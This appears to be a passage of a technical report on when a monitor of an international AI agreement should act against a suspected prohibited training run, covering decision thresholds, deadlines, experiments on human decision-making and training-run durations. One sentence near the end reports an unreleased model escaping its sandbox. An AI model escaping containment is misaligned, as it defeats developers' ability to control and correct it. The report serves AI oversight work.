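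The two-date example fits the general result. From a posterior of 50%, the monitor's lowest expected cost rises from 38.5 units in week one to 42.4 in week two and 46.3 in week three, while the waiting region narrows. By the start of week four, the first dangerous weeks have passed, so the cost drops to 33.7 and the region widens abruptly. The cost then rises again as weeks seven and eight approach.

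When the deadline is random, the direction also depends on what happens when it arrives. Camboni and Durandard report the following results for a hazard that only rises or only falls.

| When the deadline arrives, the decision-maker is | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| no better off than if it had already stopped | waiting region shrinks | waiting region grows |
| at least as well off as under any earlier decision | waiting region grows | waiting region shrinks |

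(Where they discuss examples, they give some of these directions in reverse, but their formal proposition and their introduction agree with the table.)

The top row covers a run that finishes before the monitor reaches a decision, and an owner who is waiting for a good moment to sell an asset but may be forced to sell early. The owner should accept a lower price as a forced sale becomes more likely. If the deadline removes the opportunity and leaves the decision-maker with nothing, the hazard acts as a discount rate, so growing time pressure has the same effect as growing impatience.

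The bottom row covers a date when the truth comes out. Suppose an inspection will settle the question at no loss to the monitor and has a 50% chance of taking place this week. At a posterior of 75%, the monitor would normally rule, with an expected loss of 25. If it waits a week and rules only if there has been no inspection, its expected loss is 17.5, made up of 5 for the look and 12.5 from error. The more likely the inspection is, the more evidence the monitor should require before acting without it. Whether the threshold rises or falls as a deadline approaches therefore depends on what happens at the deadline.

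### When the expected date passes quietly

Suppose the monitor in the two-date example opens its file in week three with a posterior of 50%. It waits, the run doesn't finish, and the week's sign is positive, so the posterior rises to 70%. That would have been far above the action threshold of 53.9% in week three, but the threshold in week four is 72.3%. The monitor should therefore look again, because its expected loss is 28.7 if it does and 30 if it acts.

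The threshold was low in week three because there might have been no later chance to act. That danger has passed for now, so the change is justified even though it can look like indecision. The closing threshold changes too, falling from 46.1% to 27.7%, so a file that the monitor closed at 40% in week three would be worth reopening in week four, if the rules allow it.

The threshold goes back up only if the hazard drops, and the hazard doesn't always drop when the expected date passes without a finish. Suppose the monitor expects the run to finish around the end of week ten, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of two weeks. If the run is still going when a given week starts, the chance that it finishes during that week is 18% for week nine, 38% for week eleven and 58% for week thirteen. On this estimate, a run that has passed week ten is overdue and could end at any moment,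 so there is even less reason to wait than before.

The threshold should therefore depend on the most likely reason nothing has happened. If that is a delay of a few days, the threshold should stay low or keep falling. If instead the monitor probably assumed the wrong schedule and the run is much longer, the hazard has dropped and the threshold should rise.

A falling hazard can also come from not knowing the pace, even without two separate dates. Suppose the monitor gives equal odds to a fast schedule with a constant hazard of 30% a week and a slow one with a constant 5%. The overall hazard in week one is 17.5%. Each week without a finish makes the slow schedule more plausible, so the hazard falls to 10.7% by week five and 7% by week nine. Over the same period, the action threshold rises from 52.8% to 57.5% and then 60.1%, although it would be constant under either schedule alone.

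That calculation assumes that the monitor assigns probabilities to the two schedules. Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing decisions under model uncertainty*, consider a more cautious decision-maker that wants the best guaranteed result across every model it finds plausible. If the models differ only about the time remaining, this decision-maker acts as soon as acting is optimal under any one of them, even if its best initial plan was to wait longer. With a posterior of 50%, a cautious monitor would rule immediately, because at a hazard of 30% waiting is not optimal at any posterior, whereas a monitor that averages the two schedules would take another look. Auster and Kellner also find that if the payoff from acting is uncertain as well, the cautious decision-maker often has reason to wait longer than it first planned.

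### Can the monitor tell whether the run is over?

So far the monitor has known each week whether the run was still going. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) distinguishes random deadlines that come with a warning, called a herald, from those that arrive without one. It describes a decision-maker without a herald as "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff." A decision-maker that responds to a herald at once still meets the deadline.

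A reliable warning removes most of the deadline's effect on the action threshold. With a constant hazard of 12.5% and no warning, the threshold is 56.3%. If the monitor always gets a warning in time to rule on the evidence it already has, the threshold is 69.2%, much closer to the 73.9% that applies with no deadline. But the warning has to come early enough to allow for the response time. A day's notice that a run is about to finish is of little use if stopping the machines takes two weeks.

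Campbell and colleagues study a decision-maker who tries to claim a reward before it disappears. They show that the analysis is the same whether or not the decision-maker can see that the deadline has passed. A late attempt neither gains nor loses anything, so the decision-maker can plan as if the reward were still there.

A false accusation, by contrast, does harm even if the suspected run would already have ended. Let s be the probability, if the suspicion is true, that the run is still going and the monitor can still prevent the harm. The expected loss from failing to act is then sL rather than L, and the terminal threshold rises from A/(A + L) to A/(A + sL). With equal losses and an even chance that the run is already over, the monitor needs a posterior of 66.7% rather than 50%. This is a reason to require more evidence after the expected date if the monitor can't see whether the run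 has ended, even if the hazard hasn't dropped.

All of these calculations also treat the finish date as unrelated to whether the suspicion is true. That is reasonable if the site is certainly training something, but not if only a real violation has a deadline. A later section works through this second case, and *Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022) analyzes a simple version of it, with a memoryless deadline under one hypothesis and none under the other. In this case, a date that passes without any sign of a finished model is evidence about the suspicion itself, so the posterior changes as well as the threshold.

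## When does an approaching deadline leave the threshold flat or raise it?

In the standard weekly example, the action threshold fell because each look added to the loss, the last sign was no more informative than the first, running out of time was at least as bad as guessing, and the monitor aimed only to minimize expected loss. If any of these conditions changes, the threshold may stay high until the last moment, stay flat or rise.

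### Free looks and an exact date

Suppose looking at the data carries no penalty and the last date is known exactly. Any decision available today will still be available on the last date, with no added penalty and more evidence. Deciding early therefore never helps, and it hurts whenever later evidence would have changed the decision.

When each sign is right 70% of the time and either error loses 100 units, the monitor can stop early without doing worse only if the remaining signs can't overturn its decision. A run of n negative signs divides the odds by (7/3)ⁿ, so acting now is as good as waiting only when the odds are at least (7/3)ⁿ. The posterior must therefore be at least 92.7% with three signs left, 84.5% with two and 70% with one. If the evidence arrives continuously with Gaussian noise, later evidence could always overturn the decision, so the monitor should wait at every posterior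 below 100% until the last moment, when the threshold drops to A/(A + L).

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, give a general argument that stopping early is justified only if observation has a cost. A tester can replace any rule that sometimes rejects a hypothesis before the last date with one that waits until that date and then rejects in exactly the same cases. Both rules catch the same share of false hypotheses and wrongly reject the same share of true ones, so a tester who cares only about those two rates has no reason to stop early.

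For a real monitor, a week of satellite time may cost very little compared with a wrong decision. If each look adds 1 unit instead of 5, the action threshold is 88.7% with three looks left, 82.1% with two and 69% with one, not far below the free-look values. Such a monitor should mostly wait, unless the date is uncertain. If looks are free but the deadline arrives without warning at a constant hazard of 12.5% a week, and being too late loses 100 units, the threshold is 62.3% every week. The risk of missing the deadline lowers the threshold, as the charge for looking did before.

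### A deadline that is cheap to miss

In the earlier example, a site is openly training a model, and the monitor must rule on whether the run is too large. In this version, if the monitor hasn't ruled by a known last date, a panel takes over the case, at a loss of 20 units whether or not the run is too large. Each week the case stays open still adds 5 units of loss.

On the last date, ruling against the operator has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), which is below the panel's 20 only if p is above 80%. Ruling for the operator is better than the panel only if p is below 20%. If p is between 20% and 80%, the monitor should let the date pass. More generally, if missing the deadline adds a loss of d, letting it pass is best when p is between d/L and 1 − d/A. This range exists whenever d is less than AL/(A + L), which is 50 units here. This is why Frazier and Yu's theorem requires d to be at least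 half the loss from an error.

When the date is far away, the panel isn't worth waiting for because each week of waiting loses 5 units, and the threshold is close to its no-deadline value of 73.9%. As the date approaches, waiting for the panel loses fewer units, and the threshold rises to 79.2% with two looks left and 82.3% with one. It then falls to 80% on the date itself, when there is no sign left to wait for.

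If the deadline's date is uncertain and the penalty for reaching it is small enough, the chance of it arriving lowers the expected loss from taking another observation, so a higher hazard rate makes waiting more attractive. Camboni and Durandard note that a fixed deadline can also make slower decisions more accurate if the payoff at the deadline is high enough.

A monitor has a reason to stall if an agreement passes unresolved cases to someone else with little penalty to the monitor. This exception to the falling threshold doesn't apply if the deadline is the completion of a dangerous run and a miss would be far worse than a likely error.

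### Evidence that improves near the end

Suppose the weekly signs are right 70% of the time, but the last one comes from an inspector's visit and is right 90% of the time. Each look again adds 5 units of loss. Just before the visit, waiting has an expected loss of 15 units, 10 from the risk of error and 5 from the look. Acting has a lower expected loss only if the posterior is above 85%, compared with 65% when the last sign is an ordinary one.

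The visit also affects the threshold in earlier weeks, but less the further away it is, because the monitor must pay for every look in between. The threshold therefore rises as the visit approaches and drops to 50% after it. With three looks left, the monitor should keep watching at a posterior of 80%, although in the standard case it would act at 72.3%.

The table compares action thresholds in the standard case with those in the three exceptions.

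| Looks left | Standard case | Free looks | Panel takes over at 20 units | Last sign right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.7% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 92.7% | 77.9% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| 1 | 65% | 70% | 82.3% | 85% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Camboni and Durandard prove a continuous version. With no deadline and a constant cost of time, the waiting region widens if learning speeds up and narrows if it slows down. They suggest that learning might speed up as someone gains experience reading the signal and slow down as they get tired. With a finite deadline, the widening result also requires the payoff at the deadline to be large enough. The drop to 50% after the visit in the inspector example shows why, since the monitor has no reason to wait once the good evidence has arrived and no more is coming.

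### A fixed limit on false accusations

So far the monitor has weighed false accusations against missed violations. An agreement might instead require that the monitor accuse no more than 5% of innocent operators, whatever the date. The monitor then doesn't need a prior probability or a measure of how bad each kind of error is. It tries to maximize its power, the chance of accusing an operator who is in violation, without exceeding the 5% limit (usually written α).

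If the monitor always collects all its evidence first, the best test it can use is Neyman and Pearson's. The monitor waits for the last observation and accuses if the total likelihood ratio is above a cut-off, chosen so that an innocent operator has a 5% chance of being accused. A sequential test can accuse at any time before the deadline, which might seem to give it an advantage.

Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, proved that it can't. When only rejection by the deadline counts, the best sequential test has exactly the same power as the best fixed-sample test. They build it from the fixed-sample test. After each observation the monitor calculates the chance that the final total will exceed the cut-off if the operator is innocent. With Gaussian data and a cut-off that uses the whole 5%, the monitor may accuse early only if this chance reaches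 100%. Write S_t for the total so far, C for the cut-off, T for the last date, σ for the noise in one observation and F for the standard normal distribution function. The chance is then

1 − F((C − S_t)/(σ√(T − t))).

This is below 1 at every time before T, because the remaining observations could still pull the total below the cut-off. So the monitor never accuses early, and its test is the classical one.

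With yes-or-no signs, the monitor can accuse early. Suppose the monitor has ten weeks, and each week's sign has a 30% chance of being positive if the operator is innocent and a 70% chance if guilty. A simple rule is to accuse if at least six of the ten signs are positive, which accuses 4.7% of innocent operators and 85% of guilty ones. The exact optimum also accuses on a few sequences with five positives, to use up the rest of the 5%. Under the simple rule, the monitor can accuse as soon as the sixth positive arrives. In week six that takes six positives in a row, with a likelihood ratio of 161, while in week ten six positives and four negatives are enough, with a likelihood ratio of 5.4. The required evidence falls because, as with free looks, the monitor stops early only when the remaining signs can't change the outcome.

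Other tests limit the chance of accusing an innocent operator however long the monitor watches. They are usually explained with a gambler who starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets against the operator's innocence at fair odds. If the operator is innocent, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the monitor can check the evidence as often as it likes and accuse when the wealth reaches 20. If the gambler bets in the standard way, the wealth is the likelihood ratio, and the threshold is four net positive signs in every week.

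If the watch was always going to end, that protection needlessly reduces the chance of catching a guilty operator. Over ten weeks, the four-sign rule flags only 2.4% of innocent operators, less than half of what the agreement allows. It flags 70% of guilty ones, compared with 85% for the six-of-ten rule. Dubey and Huo also found unused error allowance in simulations of a drug trial with ten groups of up to 31 patients, where the unlimited-horizon threshold used only between a third and two fifths of the permitted error. Calibrating to the known horizon let them lower their thresholds to 40–52% below 1/α.

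Similarly, a monitor with a six-week limit could accuse at three net positives instead of four. Its false-accusation rate would be 4.4%, and its chance of catching a real violation would rise from 44% to 56%. A shorter watch thus allows a lower threshold, but the monitor sets it at the start and doesn't lower it as the weeks pass.

*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) keeps the threshold at 1/α and changes the bets as the deadline approaches. The standard Kelly bet makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a coin comes up heads 70% of the time and the gambler bets that it isn't fair, the Kelly bet raises the logarithm of wealth by about 0.082 per toss. Growing from 1 unit to 20, the threshold when α is 0.05, takes about 36 tosses on average, so a gambler who still has only 1 unit with ten tosses left is far behind schedule. Taga and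 colleagues give conditions under which such a gambler should bet more boldly, and others under which a gambler who is ahead should bet more cautiously.

The result that the best test never rejects early depends on valuing an accusation in week one no more than one in week ten. Clerico and colleagues themselves treat this as a reason to consider other goals. In their simulations with yes-or-no data, a betting method called STaR-Bets rejected much earlier than the optimal test and had nearly as much power by the deadline. STaR-Bets also usually beat the method of Taga and colleagues.

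Clerico and colleagues also study a reward that shrinks by the same proportion with each observation. Apart from the gambler's current wealth, the problem is then the same at every date, much as with a constant hazard, and a constant bet is close to the best. This bet is larger than the Kelly bet. If the reward shrinks too quickly, the bet is so large that the gambler may never reach the threshold, and some real violations never lead to an accusation. In an example where a violation shifts each observation by a quarter of a standard deviation, the gambler is certain to reach the threshold eventually only if the time scale of the reward is at least 32 observations.

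### One threshold while waiting and another at the end

Zhang, Moustakides and Poor (2016), in *Opportunistic Detection Rules*, study a tester who may declare a suspicion true early but can reject it only after the last observation. They return to weighing penalties, and penalize delay only if the suspicion is true. This suits fault detection, where a real fault needs a quick response but there is no hurry to announce that everything is normal.

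In one example with at most 50 observations, each observation carries a penalty of 1 unit. If the penalty for an error is 20 units, the threshold falls toward the end, as in the standard case. If it is only 2 units, the threshold rises, and at 10 units the threshold overshoots slightly. In all three cases, the threshold is constant until about the last ten observations.

The threshold can rise as the deadline approaches if the monitor can accuse early but can't close the file early. Suppose each week of delay adds a loss of 60 if there is a run and nothing if there isn't, and each error adds a loss of 100. With one look left and a posterior probability p of a run between 30% and 70%, accusing now has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), and waiting has one of 60p + 30. Accusing is therefore better above 43.8%. The threshold is 39.3% with two looks left and 50% on the last date. The monitor accuses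 on weaker evidence early because its only alternative is to keep the file open, which adds a large loss if the run is real. If it could also close the file early, it would never wait, and the threshold would be 50% throughout.

Zhang and colleagues then let the last observation come at a random time, with a constant hazard, and assume that the tester learns it is the last when it arrives. The best rule uses two thresholds. A running threshold stays constant while more observations may come. When the last observation arrives, the tester switches to a terminal threshold, which depends only on the prior and the penalties for the two kinds of error. The running threshold is higher than the terminal one if the penalties for errors are large relative to the penalty for delay, and lower if they are small.

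When the false-accusation rate is fixed, the chance of a miss under the best fixed-sample test shrinks exponentially as the maximum number of observations N grows. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a rule with early accusations can achieve the same exponential rate while using, on average, a fraction of N that shrinks toward zero when the suspicion is true. One such rule has only two decision points, an early one and the last. So with plenty of data available, even a slight preference for acting sooner is enough reason to abandon the never-early test.

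### Thresholds that fall without any deadline

A threshold can also fall without a deadline if the monitor doesn't know how much is at stake. Suppose the agreement limits the size of training runs, and a wrong ruling does more harm the further the run's true size is from the limit. If the monitor knows that the run is either half or twice the limit, a long stretch of mixed evidence is just noise, and the monitor should keep the same threshold. If the run could be any size, the same evidence suggests that its size is close to the limit. A wrong ruling would then do little harm, so the monitor may as well rule.

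Fudenberg and colleagues prove both halves of this for a tester who pays a constant cost c per unit of time and has no deadline. If the size of the difference between the two options is known, the threshold is constant. If the tester starts with a normal distribution over the value of each option, the gap between the two estimated values at which the tester should stop falls steadily toward zero. At late times, the corresponding threshold on the accumulated signal is approximately

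1/(2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²)),

where σ₀² is the initial variance of each value and α here is the noise in the signal. Once t is large, doubling it roughly halves this threshold and divides the required gap in estimated values by four.

The threshold on the raw signal can rise even though the gap always falls. Fudenberg and colleagues found that in some settings this threshold rises at first and then falls, because the same accumulated signal is weaker evidence after a long observation than after a short one. Anyone comparing thresholds over time therefore has to say which quantity they are measuring.

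In this model, the tester learns that the choice matters less, while each new piece of evidence moves the estimates less. Camboni and Durandard call these the relevance effect and the learning effect. They separate the two by giving every error the same penalty, however close the options are, and find that the threshold still falls.

The reason is the slowdown that Ekström and Vaicenavicius found for a tester who doesn't know how strong the evidence should be. For a normal prior with variance γ² on that strength, the speed at which a given posterior moves is proportional to

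γ/√(1 + γ²t).

If γ is 1, a posterior of 50% moves half as fast at time 3 as at the start, and a third as fast at time 8. Waiting therefore becomes less useful while the penalty for it stays the same, even though there is no deadline. The speed stays constant only if the evidence has exactly two possible strengths, so the constant threshold of the classical test is a special case.

Moving the deadline would help distinguish the explanations. If the deadline causes the threshold to fall, a later deadline should delay the fall. If unknown stakes or slower learning cause it, the fall should depend mainly on how long the tester has been watching. The timing also differs. In the standard weekly example, nearly all of the fall came in the last two looks, whereas under unknown stakes the gap starts falling at once.

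| Condition | What happens to the action threshold |
|---|---|
| Costly looks, equally informative signs, known date, deadline costly to miss | Falls, mostly in the last few looks |
| Free looks, exact date | Stays at certainty with Gaussian evidence, then drops to A/(A + L) |
| Deadline cheaper to miss than a likely error | Rises as the date nears |
| Much better evidence due near the end | Rises until that evidence arrives, then drops |
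| Delay costly only if the suspicion is true, errors cheap, no early closing | Rises to the terminal threshold |
| Fixed false-accusation rate, only power by the deadline counts | No early accusation with Gaussian evidence |
| Fixed false-accusation rate, constant wealth threshold | Flat, though a shorter watch allows a lower level |
| Constant hazard, last observation announced | Flat, then switches to the terminal threshold |
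| Unknown stakes or signal strength, no deadline | Falls |

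## Do people lower their threshold as a deadline nears?

In experiments, people sometimes lower their threshold as time passes, but not reliably, and often when in theory they shouldn't. In most of these experiments, people make quick judgments about something on a screen, such as whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right. Psychologists model each judgment, called a trial, as a sequential test. The standard models keep the threshold fixed during a trial, while rival models use a collapsing boundary, a threshold that falls as the seconds pass.

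### Why researchers rarely see the threshold

In the dots task, an experimenter records each person's answer and response time but can't see how much evidence the person had gathered by then. Researchers therefore fit several models to the answers and response times to see which fits best, but quite different models can predict nearly the same data.

The main difficulty is that a rising urge to respond can be equivalent to a falling threshold. If a person responds when the evidence x plus an urge u(t) reaches a fixed level b, the condition x + u(t) ≥ b is the same as x ≥ b − u(t), so the evidence needed falls as the urge grows. If the level is 4 units and the urge grows from zero by half a unit a second, 2 units of evidence are enough after four seconds. *Of monkeys and men* (2015) describes a version in which the urge multiplies the accumulated evidence instead. The threshold is then b/u(t),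 which also falls as the urge grows.

Brain recordings can sometimes distinguish a falling threshold from a rising urge to respond. Hanks and colleagues (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, recorded from monkeys judging moving dots, in a region where activity rises as evidence accumulates. They found an extra signal that grew with time regardless of how the dots moved, so the animals needed less evidence to respond as time passed. O'Connell and colleagues (2018) review this work in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*. They add that the signal rose more steeply under pressure to be fast, and that total activity still reached a common level just before each response. In these neurons, the threshold looks fixed and the urge rises. The two descriptions are equivalent if the only question is how much evidence an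 observer demands.

### A task that shows the threshold

Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, avoided the problem by having participants watch a canoe on a screen. The canoe starts in the middle and moves one step left or right every half second, more often toward the correct one of two flags. The participant presses a key to predict which flag it will reach. Each step is an independent sign, like the monitor's weekly ones, so the canoe's position shows the net evidence, and its position at the key press shows the threshold.

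The first experiment had 26 usable participants, who each played 40 one-minute rounds for money. In easy trials, the canoe moved in the correct direction 65% of the time, and participants won 20 coins for a right answer or lost 20 for a wrong one. In hard trials, it moved in the correct direction only 51% of the time, and they won or lost one coin. Participants saw a colored face before each trial that indicated whether it would be easy or hard. A trial counted as wrong if they hadn't answered within 15 seconds.

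The best rule for hard trials is to guess immediately, because even four net steps to one side would raise the posterior to only 54%, and the time is better spent on easy trials. In easy trials, the best threshold is about 155 pixels from the center, which is between three and four net steps, or a posterior between 86% and 92%. It stays near that level for about 13 seconds and then, as in the weekly example, drops steeply at the end, so that the participant answers before time runs out.

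Most participants lowered their thresholds, but not along that curve. Khodadadi and colleagues compared four pairs of models that differed only in whether the threshold could change during a trial. In every pair, the model with a changing threshold fit better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Relative to the best fixed-threshold model, the canoe's position at the key press fell by about 3.7 pixels per second. This is a modest fall, amounting to less than one 45-pixel step over ten seconds.

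Slow responses tended to come at positions closer to the center, which is hard to explain as an artifact of people's caution varying from one trial to the next. Such variation would tend to put slow responses further from the center, because a higher threshold takes longer to reach.

It is much less clear that the deadline caused the fall. The median response in easy trials took a little over three seconds, when the best threshold is still flat. Khodadadi and colleagues suggest that participants were reluctant to spend long on any one trial because a round lasted only a minute. But the best threshold already accounts for that pressure, and it doesn't fall until about 13 seconds. By the last five rounds, 12 of the 26 participants had still not learned the much simpler strategy of guessing at once in hard trials.

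A second experiment, with 20 usable participants, removed the face that showed how hard each trial was. In easy trials, the canoe now moved the right way 75% of the time. Here the best single threshold falls during the trial, because a canoe still near the center is probably in a hard trial that isn't worth more time. This fall is due to unknown signal strength, not a deadline. Yet for 17 or 18 of the 20 participants, depending on the score used, the best model was one in which the person first judges whether the trial is easy or hard, then applies a fixed threshold to each kind.

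So participants seemed to lower their thresholds where flat ones were better, and to keep them flat where a falling one was better. The second mistake is smaller than it sounds, because the best two-threshold strategy is itself a falling threshold with a single drop: the person answers at 135 pixels during the first 1.5 seconds and at 90 pixels after that. It earns 0.88 coins per unit of time, about 3% less than the 0.905 earned with a smoothly falling threshold. The participants' own version was further from the best one because they treated most trials as easy.

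When trials vary in difficulty, the posterior at a given position can fall with time. Suppose the canoe is 135 pixels to the right, three net steps, in a trial that was equally likely to be easy or hard. The probability that right is correct is 81% if the canoe got there in 1.5 seconds, but only 63% if it took 7.5 seconds, because slow progress suggests a hard trial, in which three net steps are weak evidence. A person who always answers at 135 pixels therefore accepts a lower posterior on slow trials. Psychologists usually define the threshold by accumulated evidence, so when they report that it stayed fixed in a task of mixed difficulty, the posterior at which people responded may still have fallen.

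### What choices and response times suggest

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) made one of the main cases for falling thresholds in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*. They analyzed data from two monkeys (2,615 and 3,534 trials) and six highly practiced people (about 560 trials each). All judged the direction of moving dots at six levels of difficulty and chose when to answer.

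Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted a threshold that could take almost any shape over time. They then ran backward induction in reverse to find the cost per second that would make this threshold optimal. The cost stayed roughly constant for a short while and then rose. For all eight subjects, the model with a changing threshold scored better than one with a constant threshold.

The size of the falling-threshold model's advantage is not very informative. For one monkey, it scored 620 and the constant-threshold model scored 48,006, where lower is better. But Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted the constant-threshold model by an older method, designed to match accuracy and average response times, and then scored it on the full spread of response times. A few trials to which it gave a tiny probability were enough to make its score far worse. The apparent rise in the cost of time also calls for caution,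 because a subject that lowered its threshold for no good reason would appear to have a rising cost too.

In *Revisiting the evidence of collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) compared models with fixed and falling thresholds, in what they call the first large-scale analysis of the question. Fixed thresholds fit better overall across data from humans and other primates in three types of task. Khodadadi and colleagues report that this held for most of the participants. They also cite a 2016 study of six experiments by Voskuilen and colleagues, in which fixed thresholds again fit better and thresholds that were allowed to fall hardly did.

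There are several possible reasons for the disagreement, but none of them accounts for all the results.

- **Practice.** Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on how much practice the subjects have had. That would suit the trained monkeys, but the canoe participants lowered their thresholds within a single session.
- **Speed.** Khodadadi and colleagues point out that typical responses in Voskuilen's experiments took less than 0.8 seconds, which may leave no time for a threshold to fall. But the monkeys made 95% of their decisions within about 1.1 seconds.
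- **Pay.** The canoe participants earned more for doing well, which gave them a reason to hurry. The six people in the dots study received the same pay however they performed.

### When the deadline is explicit

A deadline close enough to affect most responses gives a more direct test, but the findings conflict here too. Khodadadi and colleagues describe experiments by Karşılar and colleagues (2014) in which participants had to respond before a deadline. Participants did not lower their threshold during the trial, even though the best threshold fell.

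Two other teams found the reverse, according to *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026). Thura and colleagues found that people settled for less confidence as a response deadline approached. Murphy and colleagues found that models with falling thresholds accounted well for judgments of moving dots under a deadline. One possible explanation is that most responses come well before the deadline, when people lose little by keeping a fixed threshold. Researchers would then have few late responses in which to detect a fall.

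A driver waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car faces a natural deadline, because the turn is possible only while the gap is large enough. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2024), Zgonnikov and colleagues modeled this decision with a threshold that depends on how soon the car will arrive. The threshold falls from its full height when the car is far away to nearly zero when it is about to arrive. They could reproduce drivers' response times only with a model that included this fall.

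Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to drivers and pedestrians in *Knowing When to Move*, and called the support for falling thresholds mixed. Ten of the 28 used a falling threshold in at least one model, but only five of those also tried a fixed one. Two of the five supported the falling threshold (the left-turn study and one of pedestrians crossing a road), two supported the fixed one, and in the fifth the result depended on the criterion. A team studying overtaking fitted only falling thresholds in 2023. A year later, it found that a fixed threshold described the same data about as well, and preferred it as the simpler account.

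Two of the studies found a U shape, with people requiring the least evidence when the car was neither near nor far. None of the falling thresholds in the review can produce that pattern. Bontje and colleagues warn that a better fit for a falling threshold doesn't show that the threshold moved, since a growing urge or a change in how people take in evidence can have a similar effect. The 28 studies are also not fully independent, because several share data or model designs and 23 have an author in common with the review.

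Traffic is an imperfect test of the deadline effect because the oncoming car is both the deadline and the evidence. As it gets closer, the driver has less time to decide and a stronger reason to wait. But for a monitor, the approaching end of a training run does not necessarily change how likely the suspicion is to be true.

### From seconds to months

These experiments show that people can lower their threshold within a few seconds without being told to, but that they often fail to do so when it would help and may do so too early. This is evidence against assuming that a person under time pressure will find the best rule by instinct.

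The canoe experiment is weak evidence of how a government or an inspectorate would behave over several months. Each participant made between 350 and 450 decisions in a session and learned at once whether each was right. Even with feedback like that, people may need a lot of practice. Khodadadi and colleagues cite a study in which thresholds came close to the best values only after about 14 training sessions. An inspectorate might handle a few serious cases in a decade, and it may never find out if it wrongly closes one.

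In the canoe task, wrongly answering "left" loses as many coins as wrongly answering "right", whereas a false accusation and a missed violation have different consequences. The participant also decides alone and answers to nobody. In an inspectorate, an analyst may want to act on less evidence as the date approaches while a lawyer or a minister insists on the original standard. None of these experiments tests whose view would prevail.

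## How well can the end of a suspected training run be dated?

Participants in the canoe experiments knew that a trial would end after 15 seconds, but a monitor has to work out what the deadline is and when it will fall. The largest training runs on public record each took about three months, which is a useful starting point. But a monitor that miscounts a site's chips by a factor of two can be wrong by weeks in one direction or months in the other.

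### Which moment is the deadline?

The deadline is the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. That could be the end of training, the copying of the finished model or its first use.

If the machines stop before training ends, the operator has only an unfinished model. Once training ends, the operator can quickly copy the finished model. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which a link of 25 gigabits per second can carry in about eleven minutes. The monitor should therefore assume that soon after training ends, a copy exists elsewhere and switching off the site won't remove the model.

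A model's first use may come weeks after its training ends. OpenAI treats research, internal use and release to outsiders as separate stages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A monitor could try to act in that gap, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for intervening earlier in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Once a dangerous model exists, authorities have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires more invasive measures.

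The last useful moment may even come before training ends, because developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, suggests that the last part of training may add little. Magic measured how well its models predicted private computer code, using a score on which lower is better. A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 0.202, and one trained with ten times as many scored 0.194. These were separate runs, and a checkpoint a tenth of the way through a large run would probably be worse than a finished small model. Still, a checkpoint saved 80% of the way through training may be nearly as dangerous as the final version.

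Harm can also begin before anyone releases the model. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

### Subtracting the response time

The monitor has to decide early enough to leave time for a response. The technical part of a response can be very fast. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But OpenAI controls its own machines, while an international body first has to get the operator, or the operator's government, to comply.

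The full agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted gives some idea of how long a response might take. Inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. But challenge inspections need approval from a council that acts only by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either government could delay the response to a suspected run in its own country.

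Suppose a training run takes 98 days, its checkpoints become dangerous once 80% of the work is done, and the response takes three weeks. The first dangerous checkpoint appears on day 78, so the monitor must decide by day 57. The terminal threshold applies then, even though the run has about six weeks left. If advance preparation cut the response time to one week, the monitor could gather evidence for another two weeks.

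### How long do training runs take?

The research group Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by computation when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). If that trend continued, a frontier run would take roughly seven and a half months by December 2026.

The largest runs don't show such growth. Epoch AI's run-by-run list records a length for six runs above 10²⁵ operations.

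| Model | Published | Operations | Days of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

Grok 3 took about 17 times as many operations as GPT-4 but slightly less time, because its developer used far more computing power. Much of the growth since 2020 came before GPT-4. GPT-3, published in 2020, took only 15 days. Some of these figures are estimates, and the length of the GPT-4 run comes from leaked data, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

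The record is a much poorer guide to how long smaller runs take. Those on the list that used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations lasted from 14 days, for a video model, to 180 days, for Falcon-180B. An operator hiding a run may well have to work at this scale, using whatever chips it can conceal.

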